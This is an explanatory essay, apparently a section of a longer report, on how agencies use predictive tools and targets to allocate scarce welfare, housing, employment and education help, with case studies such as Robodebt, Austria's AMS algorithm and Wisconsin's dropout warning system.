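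The rule gives states good reasons to automate some checks. Software can compare the wages a household reports with employers' records, or flag the cases most likely to contain a mistake for review. Used well, such checks would also help families who receive too little, because underpayments count towards the error rate as well.

However, the error rate covers only households that receive benefits. Federal reviewers examine refusals separately, and the new law does not charge states for wrongful ones. If software queries the payslips of a mother whose hours change every week and she gives up on her claim, the state's error rate does not rise. It may even fall, because irregular wages are easy to get wrong. A state that set its software to query every doubtful case would protect its budget, but it might turn away many families who qualified.

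This is a prediction, since no study has yet examined what states have automated because of the charge. In an APHSA survey that OPB describes, most state agencies were already analysing the causes of their errors, which came about equally from recipients and administrators, and many planned to add staff. Hiring has also become more expensive for them because, as Brookings points out, the same law raises states' share of administrative costs from 50% to 75%. The survey also suggested that some states might end food aid altogether.

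### Robodebt's savings target

In its 2015 budget, the Australian government counted on saving $1.7 billion over five years by tightening its checks on welfare payments. Robodebt was part of that plan. The Department of Human Services compared the income people had reported each fortnight with their yearly income in tax records. If the two did not match and the person could not explain why, the software spread the yearly income evenly over the fortnights and calculated a debt from the result.

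Suppose a woman earns $1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and claims benefits for the other 13 fortnights, correctly reporting no income. The software averages her yearly income of $13,000 to $500 a fortnight. If her benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar she earns above $100, the software calculates an overpayment of $200 for each fortnight she claimed. It bills her for $2,600, although she owes nothing.

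Before Robodebt, a mismatch gave staff a reason to investigate, and they could ask employers for payslips. Under the new scheme, the person had to disprove the debt, sometimes with payslips that were several years old. Leaving out the investigation saved staff work, and the department went from about 20,000 reviews a year to as many as 20,000 a week.

A royal commission found in 2023 that government lawyers had advised in 2014 that this use of averages did not fit the law, yet the proposal that went to cabinet said no new legislation was needed. Once the savings were in the budget, stopping the scheme would have created a shortfall, and averaging continued until late 2019. The commission had internal documents and sworn testimony, so the evidence of how officials made these decisions is much stronger than in the nH Predict case. But it cannot show that officials would have stopped sooner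 without a savings target, since they may also have believed that many people were cheating.

In 2021 the Federal Court approved a settlement with the scheme's victims. By then the government had accepted that it had unlawfully raised about $1.76 billion in debts against about 433,000 people, and it had repaid about $750 million. In September 2025 it agreed to pay another $475 million in compensation.

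### The case for targets and savings-linked pay

Supporters of these arrangements point out that a doctor whom Medicare pays for each service already has an incentive to provide more of them. CMS's *Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model Request for Applications* (2025) cites an estimate that waste makes up 25% of American health spending. Some of that waste injures people, because an unnecessary operation carries the same risks as a necessary one. A contractor paid from savings has more reason to look hard for waste than one paid only for the cost of reviewing claims, and it costs taxpayers little if it finds none.

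The same argument applies to food benefits. The Foundation for Government Accountability (2025), an advocacy group, argues that error rates stayed high because states had too little reason to reduce them. It also says the official rates are too low because they leave out mistakes of up to $58 in fiscal 2026. Making states pay part of the bill gives programme officials a stake in getting payments right. But the latest error rates mostly reflect how states worked before the law requiring this passed, so there is no evidence yet that it has reduced mistakes.

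There is good evidence that requiring approval in advance can cut spending. CMS reports that when it introduced the requirement for some outpatient procedures, half-yearly spending on them fell from $51 million in late 2019 to $35 million in late 2023. An evaluation of the same requirement for regular non-emergency ambulance trips found no rise in emergency visits, hospital stays or deaths, although reviewers had turned down some patients' trips. But Medicare's ordinary contractors run these reviews and CMS pays them for their costs, so the results are evidence for requiring approval, but not for paying reviewers based on what they refuse. CMS could have tested that payment rule by using it in three of WISeR's six states and paying the companies' costs in the other three.

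Managers can check that practice is consistent without setting a target for agreeing with a tool, though consistency is the argument for having one. If one clinician regularly approves ten days more than another for similar patients, a manager should ask why, and can do so by reviewing a sample of each clinician's cases, including those in which the clinician accepted the forecast. A target of 1% would penalise a clinician who was right to depart from the forecast as much as one who was wrong.

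Savings are an attractive measure because they are cheap to count, while checking whether a refusal was correct means paying someone to review the file. CMS already pays for some of these reviews through its audits, and could make a wrong refusal cost a company more than the company gained from it. SNAP's reviewers already check a sample of refusals as well as payments, so Congress could have charged states for mistakes in both.

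## Who comes first when not everyone can be helped?

A programme with fewer places than applicants needs a rule about whom to serve first, even if its tool is accurate and its staff are free to use their judgement. Two reasonable rules can produce opposite results from the same predictions.

Suppose a home-care scheme has one place left and three applicants. A model estimates each person's chance of entering a care home within a year, with and without the scheme's help.

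| Applicant | Risk without help | Risk with help | Reduction | Months waited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 90% | 85% | 5 points | 2 |
| Omar | 70% | 50% | 20 points | 14 |
| Lena | 50% | 15% | 35 points | 6 |

If the agency ranks people by need, meaning their risk without help, the order is Ruth, Omar, Lena. If it ranks them by expected benefit, meaning how far help would lower the risk, the order is Lena, Omar, Ruth. If it goes by waiting time, Omar comes first.

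The choice matters more as the scheme grows. With 100 places and 300 applicants, 100 like each of these three, serving the neediest would prevent about 5 moves into a care home, while serving those who gain most would prevent about 35. But under the second rule the 100 people at greatest risk would get nothing, and the agency, if it were honest, would have to tell them that it refused them because their prospects were too poor. Better data would make the figures in the table more accurate, but the agency would still have to decide whether to rank people by need or by benefit.

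Benefit is usually harder to estimate than need. An agency sees how a person fared either with help or without it, so it has to infer the other outcome from similar people. Das (2022), in *Local Justice and the Algorithmic Allocation of Scarce Societal Resources*, warns that some kinds of people may seldom have received a given service, which leaves little data for that inference. An agency that ranks people by benefit therefore accepts a less certain ranking and has more reason to pay for better data.

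### The main rules and the case for each

The political theorist Jon Elster coined the term "local justice" for how institutions such as draft boards and transplant bodies distribute scarce goods and burdens. Each institution sets rules for what it distributes, and a fair rule for kidneys may be a poor one for school places. Fair decisions by separate institutions can also add up to an unfair result for one group. Das, a computer scientist, wants designers of algorithms to start from this work. Designers usually take their goals from economics, most often maximizing total welfare, while real institutions often follow priorities that don't correspond to any such total.

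Serving the neediest first protects people from being dismissed as not worth helping. Transplant programmes commonly give organs from deceased donors to the sickest patients, although operating on healthier patients sooner might produce better results overall. Das's explanation is that people would otherwise fear that society might abandon them, and that this fear harms everyone. The rule works worst when help comes too late to change much, as in Ruth's case.

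The case for greatest benefit first is that a place given to someone who gains little could have helped someone else more. Giving the place to Ruth lowers her risk by 5 points, when it could have lowered Lena's by 35. Army medics follow this rule when they pass over the wounded who will recover anyway and those nobody can save. Das cites work with Nguyen and Garnett (2021) on the "price of fairness", the total welfare an agency loses by following a given rule. The loss was often smaller when the agency served the people who would gain the most than when it served the most vulnerable.

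This rule differs from choosing the people who will be best off afterwards, as a selective school does when it admits the most gifted pupils, but the two are easy to confuse. A fourth applicant with a 5% risk without help and a 4% risk with it would come first if the agency chose those who would be best off, even though help would lower her risk by only one percentage point. An agency that ranks people by how well similar past participants did after a programme may be making this mistake.

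Ranking applicants by waiting time requires no model, because the agency already has their application dates, and applicants can't move up by exaggerating their symptoms. Das mentions reports of people giving false answers to get a better score from homelessness services in Los Angeles. A queue also eventually serves everyone who can wait long enough. But it favours people who heard about the programme early, and it ignores how quickly someone is getting worse.

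A lottery gives every eligible person the same chance, regardless of persistence or connections. This is attractive when the agency cannot tell them apart on anything that matters. Jain, Creel and Wilson (2024), in *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized*, cite lotteries for places at some public schools and medical schools and for COVID-19 treatments.

Some agencies put a group or a locality first, often through a quota. Shelters give priority to people fleeing domestic violence, because fleeing abuse signals a danger that a general score may miss. Residents of a district may have a special claim on housing there if moving away would cut them off from family and work. But the people who write such rules may favour people like themselves. In the 1960s, a Seattle committee that decided which kidney patients got dialysis relied heavily on judgements of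 social worth that favoured people with money.

Das suggests that algorithms could help people choose a rule as well as apply it. Lee and colleagues (2019) built a system in which the people affected by a decision each construct a model of their own views, and the system combines the models' choices by vote. This gives more people a say than a single committee would, although the vote can still reproduce participants' prejudices.

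### Austria puts the middle first

Austria's public employment service, the AMS, wanted to fund expensive training where it would do the most good. In October 2018 it announced an algorithm that would sort job seekers into three groups by their predicted chance of finding work. In *Algorithmic Profiling of Job Seekers in Austria* (2020), Allhutter, Cech and colleagues reconstructed the plan from technical papers, policy documents and the agency's answers to official inquiries.

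| Group | Predicted chance of work | Planned support |
|---|---|---|
| A, high | Over 66% for at least 3 months' work in the next 7 months | Less, because they will probably find a job anyway |
| B, middle | Everyone else | Most of the spending on training |
| C, low | Under 25% for at least 6 months' work in the next 2 years | Less, with an outside organisation supervising them |

The AMS said that in its experience, expensive programmes did little to improve the hiring chances of groups A and C. This is the medics' rule applied to unemployment, but the rule requires knowing how much training would improve a person's chance of finding work, and the algorithm predicted only whether they would find it. Suppose two people each have a 20% chance of work, and a course would raise the first person's chance to 45% and the second's to 22%. Both would be in group C, and neither would be likely to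 get the course.

The score came from a logistic regression, a formula that adds up a coefficient for each characteristic and converts the sum into a probability. The characteristics included age group, gender, citizenship, education, health impairment and work history. In an example the developers published, being female carried a coefficient of −0.14, and caring duties counted only for women. If −0.14 applied at both thresholds, a woman otherwise identical to a man with a 26% chance would score about 23%, which would put her in group C, with less support, and him in group B. But a woman otherwise identical to a man with a 67% chance would score about 64%, which would put her in group B, with more support than he would get.

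Johannes Kopf, the head of the AMS, defended the design by saying that the system takes the reality of the labour market into account but "logically it cannot discriminate itself", according to the Austrian Academy of Sciences' *AMS algorithm*, a page by a research institute critical of the tool. Kopf is right that a prediction can be accurate because employers discriminate, but the AMS still had to choose how to respond to a low prediction. Its rule could push a job seeker into the group that got less help because of employers' prejudice, which would have brought her more help under a neediest-first rule.

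Allhutter and colleagues trace this choice to austerity. The number of registered job seekers rose from just under 250,000 in 2011 to about 350,000 in 2017 while the agency's budget stagnated, and Austria's Court of Auditors described the algorithm as a project to increase efficiency. The responsible ministry later expected it to save on staff and other resources. The government also planned to cut support for refugees, a high proportion of whom the algorithm placed in group C. Allhutter and colleagues also warn of a feedback loop in which people in group C get less help, fail to find work and so confirm the prediction, and this result feeds into the next version of the model.

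Their documents are good evidence of what officials wanted, but they can't show what happened to job seekers, because the study covers the period before and during the test phase and did not observe advisers at work. Austria's Ombudsman Board criticised the AMS on the grounds that accurate predictions of failure meant its support had not improved these people's chances. That could be because expensive courses don't work for group C, or because the AMS had offered them the wrong kind of help.

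The AMS responded to warnings about lost support by saying that advisers would make the final decision and tended to judge people's chances more pessimistically than the software did. It had also set the thresholds so that most mistakes would put people in group B, where they would get more help. Job seekers under 25 would keep full support whatever their group. According to PPC Land's *Austrian court rules employment algorithm complies with GDPR Article 22*, the low group would have kept access to 90–95% of support measures and lost only expensive specialised training. That is a much smaller loss than the public debate implied, though it probably accounted for more than 5–10% of spending.

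Austria's Data Protection Authority banned the tool in August 2020, effective 1 January 2021, the day the AMS had planned to make it compulsory. The authority saw no adequate legal basis for the profiling and feared that advisers with shortened appointments would routinely adopt the score. A federal court sided with the AMS in December 2020, but a higher court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2023), annulled that judgment. Two weeks earlier, the European Court of Justice had ruled in a credit-scoring case that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if whoever receives it relies heavily on it.

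The federal court reconsidered the case and ruled for the AMS again on 1 September 2025. It found that advisers had real authority because they interviewed each job seeker before deciding and the software could not overwrite their corrections. Eurofound's *Austrian Court (BVwG) rules Public Employment Service (AMS) Algorithm Complies with GDPR* (2025) notes that the regulator could still attempt an extraordinary appeal. But the AMS had already deleted the system and its data in autumn 2020, at a loss Kopf put at about €2.5 million, and The International's *AMS Wins Legal Battle Over Scrapped Job-Matching Tool* reports that the AMS will not revive the project. The case concerned data protection and who made the decision, so no court ruled on whether the middle group should come first. The tool never got beyond a pilot, and Austria did not find out whether the policy would have put more people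 in work.

### Housing for homeless people

Los Angeles has used scores in the opposite direction, sending people with the worst outlook to the most expensive help. American localities that receive federal homelessness money run "coordinated entry", a shared process for assessing homeless people and referring them to housing. Many providers in Los Angeles use the VI-SPDAT questionnaire to assess people. According to *Robust Active Preference Elicitation* (2020), the city at the time recommended permanent supportive housing, which combines an affordable home with a caseworker, for people who scored 12 or more. It recommended rapid rehousing, a shorter-term form of support, for those who scored 7 or less. People in between could get either.

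A neediest-first rule depends on an accurate measure of need, and there is good reason to doubt that this score is one. *Toward AI Matching Policies in Homeless Services* (2025) reports findings by the Los Angeles homelessness authority that White clients tended to score higher than others and that the score did not accurately capture vulnerability. If a Black client and a White client are equally vulnerable but score 11 and 12 on the questionnaire, only the White client is certain to be recommended for supportive housing under the old cut-offs. *Learning Resource Allocation Policies from Observational Data* (2022) notes that OrgCode, the consultancy behind the questionnaire, called for new approaches in December 2020.

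The cut-offs also weren't designed around which kind of housing kept which people housed. Kube, Das and Fowler (2019) tried to match people to programmes on that basis. They used administrative records of people who had already been homeless to predict who would become homeless again within two years. To estimate how a household would have done in a programme it never entered, they used BART, a statistical method that adds together many small decision trees. The matching improved, but at the expense of some service recipients, according to *Preventing Eviction-Caused Homelessness through ML-Informed Distribution of Rental Assistance* (2024).

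An invented case with two households shows why some people lose. One place is in supportive housing and the other in a shelter.

| Household | Chance of returning to homelessness after supportive housing | After a shelter |
|---|---|---|
| Family 1 | 20% | 50% |
| Family 2 | 30% | 40% |

If Family 2 has the supportive place, the expected number of returns is 0.3 + 0.5 = 0.8. Swapping the families cuts it to 0.2 + 0.4 = 0.6, a quarter fewer, without adding places or money. But Family 2's risk rises from 30% to 40%. An official defending the swap would be telling Family 2 that it has to bear a greater risk because another family responds better to the same help. The 10-point increase is also a prediction, since nobody has seen how Family 2 would do in the shelter.

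Phebe Vayanos and colleagues at the University of Southern California have studied the same problem using Los Angeles records. *Learning Optimal and Fair Policies for Online Allocation of Scarce Societal Resources* (2023) covers the case where people arrive one at a time and the agency does not know who will come next. It uses a "dual-price" policy, which gives each type of housing a notional price that reflects its scarcity. Each person gets the option with the largest benefit after subtracting that price. The measure of success is again whether people return to homelessness within two years.

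Suppose a program's net benefit is the number of percentage points by which it would cut a person's risk of returning to homelessness, minus a deduction of 25 points for supportive housing or 10 for rapid rehousing. For one woman, supportive housing would cut the risk by 40 points and rapid rehousing by 20. The net benefits are 15 and 10, so she gets supportive housing. For another woman, the cuts would be 30 and 22 points. Her net benefits are 5 and 12, so she gets rapid rehousing, although supportive housing would help her more. The larger deduction holds the supportive place for a later arrival who would gain more from it. The deductions let caseworkers decide on the spot without seeing the rest of the queue.

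Ranking by benefit raises a problem of racial fairness. *Learning Resource Allocation Policies from Observational Data* cites evidence that outcomes in supportive housing are worse for Black clients in Los Angeles. If that means they gain less from it, a rule that gives places to the people who would benefit most will give Black clients fewer places because the service has worked badly for them. The 2023 study therefore checked fairness by race both in who receives which housing and in how people fare afterwards. An agency may not be able to equalise both, because giving two groups equal shares of places will leave their outcomes unequal if the housing works better for one of them.

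These methods all learn from past decisions, which followed the scores. If hardly anyone with a score below 8 received supportive housing, the records contain little evidence of how much it would help people with such scores. Das points out that researchers on refugee resettlement had better data because earlier officials had assigned some refugees to cities at random.

### A lottery near the cut-off

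Jain and colleagues argue that agencies should use chance deliberately, for reasons of fairness. They rely on the philosopher John Broome, who in 1990 defined a *claim* as a reason why fairness requires that a person get a good. If two patients have equal claims to one kidney, giving it to either without a lottery ignores the other's claim. Broome adds that a claim does not become worthless because it is slightly weaker than another. People with stronger claims should therefore get a better chance, but everyone with a claim should get some chance, which Broome calls a "surrogate satisfaction" for those who lose.

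In a weighted lottery, each person's chance is their claim divided by the sum of everyone's claims. If the claims of Ruth, Omar and Lena are their risks without help, the sum is 0.9 + 0.7 + 0.5 = 2.1, and their chances of getting the single place are 43%, 33% and 24%. If their claims are how much help would reduce their risks, the chances are 8%, 33% and 58%. So the agency still has to decide before the draw whether to base claims on need or benefit.

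The philosopher Brad Hooker objected that a weighted lottery could give a medicine to someone who would otherwise lose a finger, while someone else died without it. Jain and colleagues accept the point and propose a partial lottery. Under their proposal, an agency gives some places outright to the people with the strongest claims, rejects those with the weakest claims and draws lots only among people near the cut-off.

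In the home-care scheme with 50 places, the woman of 78 ranked 64th, so a strict cut-off refused her. Under a partial lottery, the top 25 applicants might get places outright, and the 50 people ranked 26th to 75th would enter a draw for the other 25, with slightly better odds for those ranked higher. Her chance would be a little under one half. The person ranked 26th, who was certain of a place under the strict cut-off, would have a chance of a little over one half.

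Jain and colleagues tested a partial lottery on Swiss unemployment records from 2003, for a programme meant to reach people who would otherwise be out of work for at least a year. With places for a quarter of the applicants, 63.3% of the people chosen strictly by a model's ranking turned out to be long-term unemployed, compared with 44% of everyone in the data. Raffling half the places among people near the cut-off lowered the 63.3% figure by only 0.8 percentage points, because the model can't reliably distinguish between them.

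Another version of the lottery randomises where models disagree. The researchers trained 11 models on different samples of the data and gave places to everyone whom all 11 selected. Everyone else selected by at least one model entered a lottery for the remaining places, with better odds if more models had selected them. For one type of model, this randomised 32% of the places and lowered precision from 64.3% to 64.1%. For a single decision tree, a less stable type, it randomised 74% and lowered precision from 62.9% to 61.5%. Drawing lots for the same number of places near the cut-off would have lowered the tree's precision to 58.9%, so a lottery can noticeably reduce precision if an agency randomises too many places or includes the wrong people in the draw.

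The test also assumes that people who would stay unemployed longest have the strongest claims. By that standard, most of Austria's group C would have had priority. The experiment shows that using chance only slightly reduces accuracy in finding the neediest, but it does not show how much benefit chance would sacrifice at an agency that aimed to help the people who would gain most.

A lottery also makes it less likely that the same people lose every time. If the woman of 78 applies three years running, with 50 places and the same rank each year, a strict cut-off refuses her three times. If a lottery gives her a one in two chance each year, the probability of three refusals is one in eight. A lottery has the same benefit when several agencies use similar tools. In simulations by Jain and colleagues with more than two decision-makers, a partial lottery lowered expected success by about 2 points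 and the share of people rejected by every decision-maker by over 20%.

Some philosophers reject the framework because nobody can measure claims precisely enough to compare them. Jain and colleagues reply that any method of allocation has this problem, including strict ranking. A more practical objection is that the agency could reassess people near the cut-off instead of drawing lots among them. Reassessment is better when a second visit would settle the matter, but many predictions stay uncertain no matter how often someone visits.

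Lotteries are also harder than strict ranking to defend to the people who lose, because the agency has to admit that some people with lower scores got in by luck. But the gap between the woman's score of 71 and the cut-off of 74 may be within the tool's margin of error. If so, her rejection under strict ranking is also a matter of luck, though the agency doesn't tell her that. An agency could publish the odds of a lottery and hold the draw in public, which would prevent officials from quietly choosing the winners.

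Jain and colleagues would not use lotteries in criminal trials, because a defendant's guilt does not depend on how she compares with other defendants. The same reasoning rules out lotteries for an entitlement such as Personal Independence Payment, where a draw could only take away what the law already gives the claimant.

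## When does a better prediction help less than a larger programme?

Priority rules and lotteries share out a fixed number of places. An agency with extra money can add places or pay for a more accurate tool, so that fewer places go to people outside the target group.

The home-care scheme has 50 places for 1,000 applicants, 200 of whom are in high need. The tool gives 30 of those places to people in high need, a precision of 60%. A tool with a precision of 70% would reach 35. If the agency instead kept the old tool and paid for 75 places, the extra places would go to people lower in the ranking, so precision would fall, but even at 56% the scheme would reach 42 people in high need.

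Suppose a place costs 20,000 a year, and the agency could raise precision to 70% by paying a nurse 150 per applicant for a second visit.

| Option | Extra cost | Extra people in high need | Cost for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second visits, 50 places | 150,000 | 5 | 30,000 |
| Old tool, 75 places | 500,000 | 12 | 41,667 |

At these prices the second visits are better value, and would be until a visit cost about 208. Their benefit is limited, though, because the scheme would still have only 50 places. The 25 extra places would also provide care for 13 more people who are not in high need, but that care is counted as having no value in the table.

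An agency with 500,000 to spend could also buy both the second visits and 17 more places, which would cost 490,000. At a precision of about 67%, the scheme would then reach 45 people in high need, three more than if the agency spent everything on places.

### The prediction-access ratio

*The Relative Value of Prediction in Algorithmic Decision Making* (Perdomo, 2024) introduced the *prediction-access ratio* for comparisons like this one. The ratio requires a measure of how much good a scheme does. If the aim is to find people in the target group, the measure can be V(α, γ²), the chance that a randomly chosen applicant is both in the target group and selected. As before, α is capacity, and γ² is the squared correlation between predicted and actual need, which is 0 for a useless tool and 1 for a perfect one. In the home-care scheme, V is 30 out of 1,000, or 3%. Dividing V by the 20% of applicants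 who are in the target group gives the recall of 15%.

prediction-access ratio = (∂V/∂α) / (∂V/∂γ²)

The ratio divides the rate at which V rises with capacity, holding the tool fixed, by the rate at which V rises as the tool improves, holding capacity fixed. If the ratio is 5, one more percentage point of capacity does as much good as five more points of γ². The agency should then add places unless a point of capacity costs more than five times as much as a point of γ².

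Calculating the ratio requires an assumption about how need and errors are distributed. *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off*, by Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, uses a Gaussian model, in which actual need and the tool's errors both follow bell curves, and the errors are typically the same size for people with high predicted need as for anyone else. Under this model, a tool with 60% precision at 50 places has a γ² of about 0.27, and reaching 70% takes about 0.38. The table gives the model's results for the same tool in schemes of different sizes, each with 1,000 applicants, 200 of them in high need.

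| Places | Chance that the next person in line is in high need | Gain from 10 more places | Gain from one more point of γ² | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 67% | 6.7 people | 0.1 people | 61 |
| 50 | 51% | 5.1 people | 0.5 people | 11 |
| 200 | 32% | 3.2 people | 1.1 people | 2.8 |
| 400 | 20% | 2.0 people | 1.2 people | 1.7 |

When a programme has few places, the gain from adding places is large relative to the gain from better prediction. An extra place goes to the person just below the cut-off, and because the cut-off is high, that person is very likely to be in high need. A better tool can only change who gets the existing places, so with ten places it can change at most ten recipients.

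The choice also depends on cost, so a high ratio alone does not justify a larger programme. In the scheme with 50 places, the ratio is about 11, but the second visits were still the better buy. They raise γ² by 11 points for 150,000, or about 14,000 a point, while a point of capacity (10 places) costs 200,000, which is more than 11 times as much.

Perdomo's first model measures benefit instead of need, so an agency tries to pick the people who would gain most from help. The value of the scheme is what the agency would achieve by choosing at random plus what prediction adds. The second term is proportional to γ, the square root of the share of variation in benefit that the tool explains. When capacity (α) is below about 5% of people, the ratio of the gain from more places to the gain from better prediction is roughly γ/α, with improvements in prediction measured in steps of γ. If a tool explains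 4% of the variation, γ is 0.2, and with places for 1% of people the ratio is about 20. Perdomo's intuition is that if most people gain from the help, helping two of them is better than working hard to find the one who would gain the most.

In that model, capacity and γ should grow in proportion. In a second model, where help either works or does not, the ratio is even larger, and an agency should mostly add places until it can serve about as many people as would benefit.

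### When prediction wins

Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues found two situations in which a small improvement in prediction does more than an equal increase in capacity. One is when the tool explains almost none of the variation in outcomes. The number of people the scheme reaches depends on γ, the square root of γ², so the first improvements in γ² have the largest effect. Raising γ² from 0 to 0.01 raises γ from 0 to 0.1, but raising γ² from 0.25 to 0.26 raises it only from 0.50 to 0.51.

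The other situation occurs when the tool is nearly perfect and the number of places matches the size of the target group. Extra places would then go mostly to people outside the group, while every corrected error would give a place to someone inside it.

Between these extremes, expanding capacity usually helps at least as much as an equal step in prediction, which means the ratio is at least 1. This holds for target groups of between 3% and 50% of the population if the tool explains between 15% and 85% of the variation in outcomes and the programme has no more places than people in the target group. Most real tools explain a share of the variation within that range or just below it. However, a step in capacity often costs more than an equal step in prediction. When the researchers assumed that it cost four times as much, prediction became the better investment in more cases, though very small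 programmes still did best by expanding.

A test of the theory used records of 274,515 German job seekers and a model that predicted how long each person would be unemployed. The model explained 15% of the variation in how long people were unemployed. With places for 10% of job seekers, it found 28% of those who would be out of work for more than a year, and with places for 25% it found 56%. To find 75% of a target group, the agency needed enough places for the whole group plus about another 25% of all job seekers, so a target group of 15% required places for about 40%.

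In the same study, a small decision tree that uses at most four questions about each person and fits on one sheet of paper found slightly fewer of the people at risk than the complex model. An agency could make up the difference by adding some places to the programme. This may cost less than running the complex model, and the tree's decisions are easier to explain to caseworkers.

The calculation is limited because the researchers simulated a better model by shrinking every error in the same proportion, whereas the gains were uneven when they compared their two real models. According to Perdomo, the agency must also know what each option costs, the ratio describes only small changes to an existing scheme, and the help must actually be good for people. In a scheme that selects people for an invasive medical examination or a fraud investigation, adding capacity could harm more people, and accurate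 prediction matters much more.

### A map of the choices

An agency with suitable records can avoid the Gaussian model by calculating how much good its scheme would do at each combination of capacity and data. In *On the Meta-Design of Allocation Problems*, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues call the result a *welfare surface*. Contour lines on this surface join combinations that do equal good. The agency's best option is the combination on the highest contour it can reach within its budget.

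When a planner has found the best split of a fixed budget between places and data, the last dollar spent on each usually does the same amount of good. If it does not, the planner can do more good by moving money from one to the other. When the last dollars do equal good, the prediction-access ratio equals the ratio of the two costs.

The researchers applied this to a hypothetical cash-transfer programme in Ethiopia, using a 2015 survey of 4,694 households. Such programmes often use a *proxy means test*, a formula that estimates a household's poverty from a few easily observed facts, such as the material of its roof or whether it owns a radio. Collecting these facts requires a visit to the household, which the researchers assumed costs $13. They set the transfer at $100 a year, about 8% of an average household's consumption. Both dollar amounts are adjusted for price differences between countries.

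The programme starts with survey data on 20% of households, close to the median for such registries, and enough money to pay 5% of them. The country has 27.3 million households, and the programme spends about $137 million on transfers and $71 million on surveys. Unsurveyed households all get the average score, so the programme cannot tell which of them are poor.

If the aim is to reach as many households below the poverty line of $3 a day as possible, this balance between capacity and survey coverage is right, because one more point of capacity reaches about eight times as many of these households as one more point of coverage and costs about eight times as much. As the budget grows, the programme should expand both together.

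The answer changes if the programme counts a transfer as worth more to a poorer household. The researchers used a standard formula from development economics, in which the value of a transfer b to a household that consumes w is

value = ((w + b)^(1−ρ) − w^(1−ρ)) / (1 − ρ)

The number ρ sets how strongly the formula favours the poor. At the chosen value of 3, a $100 transfer is worth about seven times as much to a household that consumes $500 a year as to one that consumes $1,000. The simple count gives the two households equal weight if both are below the poverty line.

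Under this formula, the same programme pays too many households and surveys too few. It could do more good for the same total by moving money from transfers to surveys, and a new programme should spend much of its early budget on data. The only thing that has changed is the planner's view of how much more help matters to the very poorest than to other households, since the prices and the households are the same.

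With survey coverage fixed at 20%, the programme would do more good by paying fewer households more than $100 each. With a larger budget, the best choice switches abruptly to smaller payments for many more households. This switch disappears when the planner can vary coverage, capacity and transfer size together, so a recommendation can depend on which choices the analyst left out.

These results come from simulations and depend on the cost of a survey. If survey data stayed useful for three years, each household's data would cost about $4 a year instead of $13, while the transfers would still cost $100 a year. That would favour collecting more data, even for a programme judged only by how many poor households it reaches.

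The researchers drew up a similar map of a hypothetical German system for finding job seekers at risk of long-term unemployment. They sorted the data into five groups: personal characteristics, circumstances just before unemployment, the last job, employment history, and past contact with the employment agency. They added one group at a time, starting with the most useful. Past contact with the agency, such as earlier spells of unemployment and benefit claims, provided most of the gain, and the other groups added little.

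Nobody knows what it would cost the German agency to collect and link each group of data, so the researchers assumed, for illustration, that each group costs as much as places for another 5% of job seekers. At that price, the first group of data is worth buying even for a small programme, and after that the money should mostly go to places. A different price would change the advice on when to stop buying data, but not the finding that past contact matters most. An agency probably already holds much of its own history with a client, so the most useful group may also be the cheapest.

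Better data can also take time to collect. *The Hidden Cost of Waiting for Accurate Predictions* (Shirali and colleagues, 2025) models a planner who learns more about people by observing them for longer. Predictions about individuals improve, but the ranking of people by need can get worse on average, and waiting can reduce the good the planner can do. This is more likely when inequality is high. A planner may also not need much accuracy. *Good Allocations from Bad Estimates* (Casacuberta and Hardt, 2026) shows that very rough estimates of how much different groups would gain from help can still lead to a nearly optimal choice among them. If one village would gain 10 and another 2, estimates that are each off by 3 still rank them correctly.

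### Individual scores or whole neighbourhoods?

Instead of making predictions about individuals, an agency can help everyone in the worst-off schools or neighbourhoods. This gives some help to people who do not need it, but saves the cost of assessing each person. Shirali, Abebe and Hardt (2024), in *Allocation Requires Prediction Only if Inequality Is Low*, compared the two approaches in a mathematical model. Choosing individuals did better only when inequality between schools or neighbourhoods was low and the budget was high.

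In a simplified example, a city has ten neighbourhoods of 100 people, and 270 of its 1,000 residents need help. If the city is unequal, 90 of them live in each of three neighbourhoods and none live elsewhere. If it is equal, 27 live in each neighbourhood. Surveying every resident would show exactly who needs help, but it would cost as much as 100 places in the programme.

| City and budget | People in need reached by helping whole neighbourhoods | People in need reached by surveying everyone |
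|---|---|---|
| Unequal, 100 places | 90 | 0 |
| Unequal, 300 places | 270 | 200 |
| Equal, 100 places | 27 | 0 |
| Equal, 300 places | 81 | 200 |

In the unequal city, need can be predicted almost entirely from an address, so the survey costs more than it saves. Addresses don't help predict need in the equal city, but the survey is useful there only if the agency can pay for it and still have places left. The two zeros depend on the requirement that the agency survey everybody. If it could stop once it had found enough people in need, it would do much better with the small budget in the equal city.

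Jacobsen and Kohli (2026) extended this model in *Privacy, Prediction, and Allocation* and found that helping whole areas also does better than targeting individuals when data are expensive, when most people are badly off and when individual need is hard to predict. They added a privacy requirement, because receiving an anti-poverty benefit reveals that someone is poor. This made little difference to which approach was better.

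### Dropout scores in Wisconsin

Wisconsin's Dropout Early Warning System, which began in 2012, gave schools a score for each middle-school student's chance of finishing high school on time. It used over 40 facts about each student and labelled about 11% of students high risk. *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) evaluated the system using records on more than 200,000 students.

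The scores sorted students well. About 97% of those labelled low risk graduated on time, compared with fewer than 70% of those labelled high risk. To find out whether the label helped, the researchers compared students just on either side of the line between moderate and high risk, who were almost identical except that schools were supposed to attend to the high-risk ones first. The high-risk label raised the chance of graduating by an estimated 5 percentage points, but the margin of error ran from a 2-point fall to a 12-point rise, so the label may have had no effect.

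The researchers then trained two new models, one with all the data and one with only facts about the school, district and community, such as the school's size and the district's median income. They tested both on about 40,000 students. Of the 11% of students the full model ranked lowest, 61% graduated on time, compared with 68% of the 11% ranked lowest by the model without individual data.

Perdomo and colleagues consider the difference between a 61% and a 68% chance of graduating unimportant when choosing which students to help. If help raises both groups' chances by 5 points, giving it to either group would produce the same number of extra graduates.

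That argument is sound if help works equally well for every student who is not already almost certain to graduate, which the researchers assume for the sake of comparison. It is weaker if the state wants to reach the students most likely to fail. Among 4,400 students, 11% of the test group, the full model finds about 1,700 who will not graduate on time, about a fifth more than the roughly 1,400 found by the model without individual data.

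Choosing by school also misses struggling students in good districts. The full model gave about 10% of the students in the test less than a 90% chance of graduating, while the model without individual data did not rate them as high risk. Perdomo and colleagues respond that these students attend schools with more resources, where staff have more time for them.

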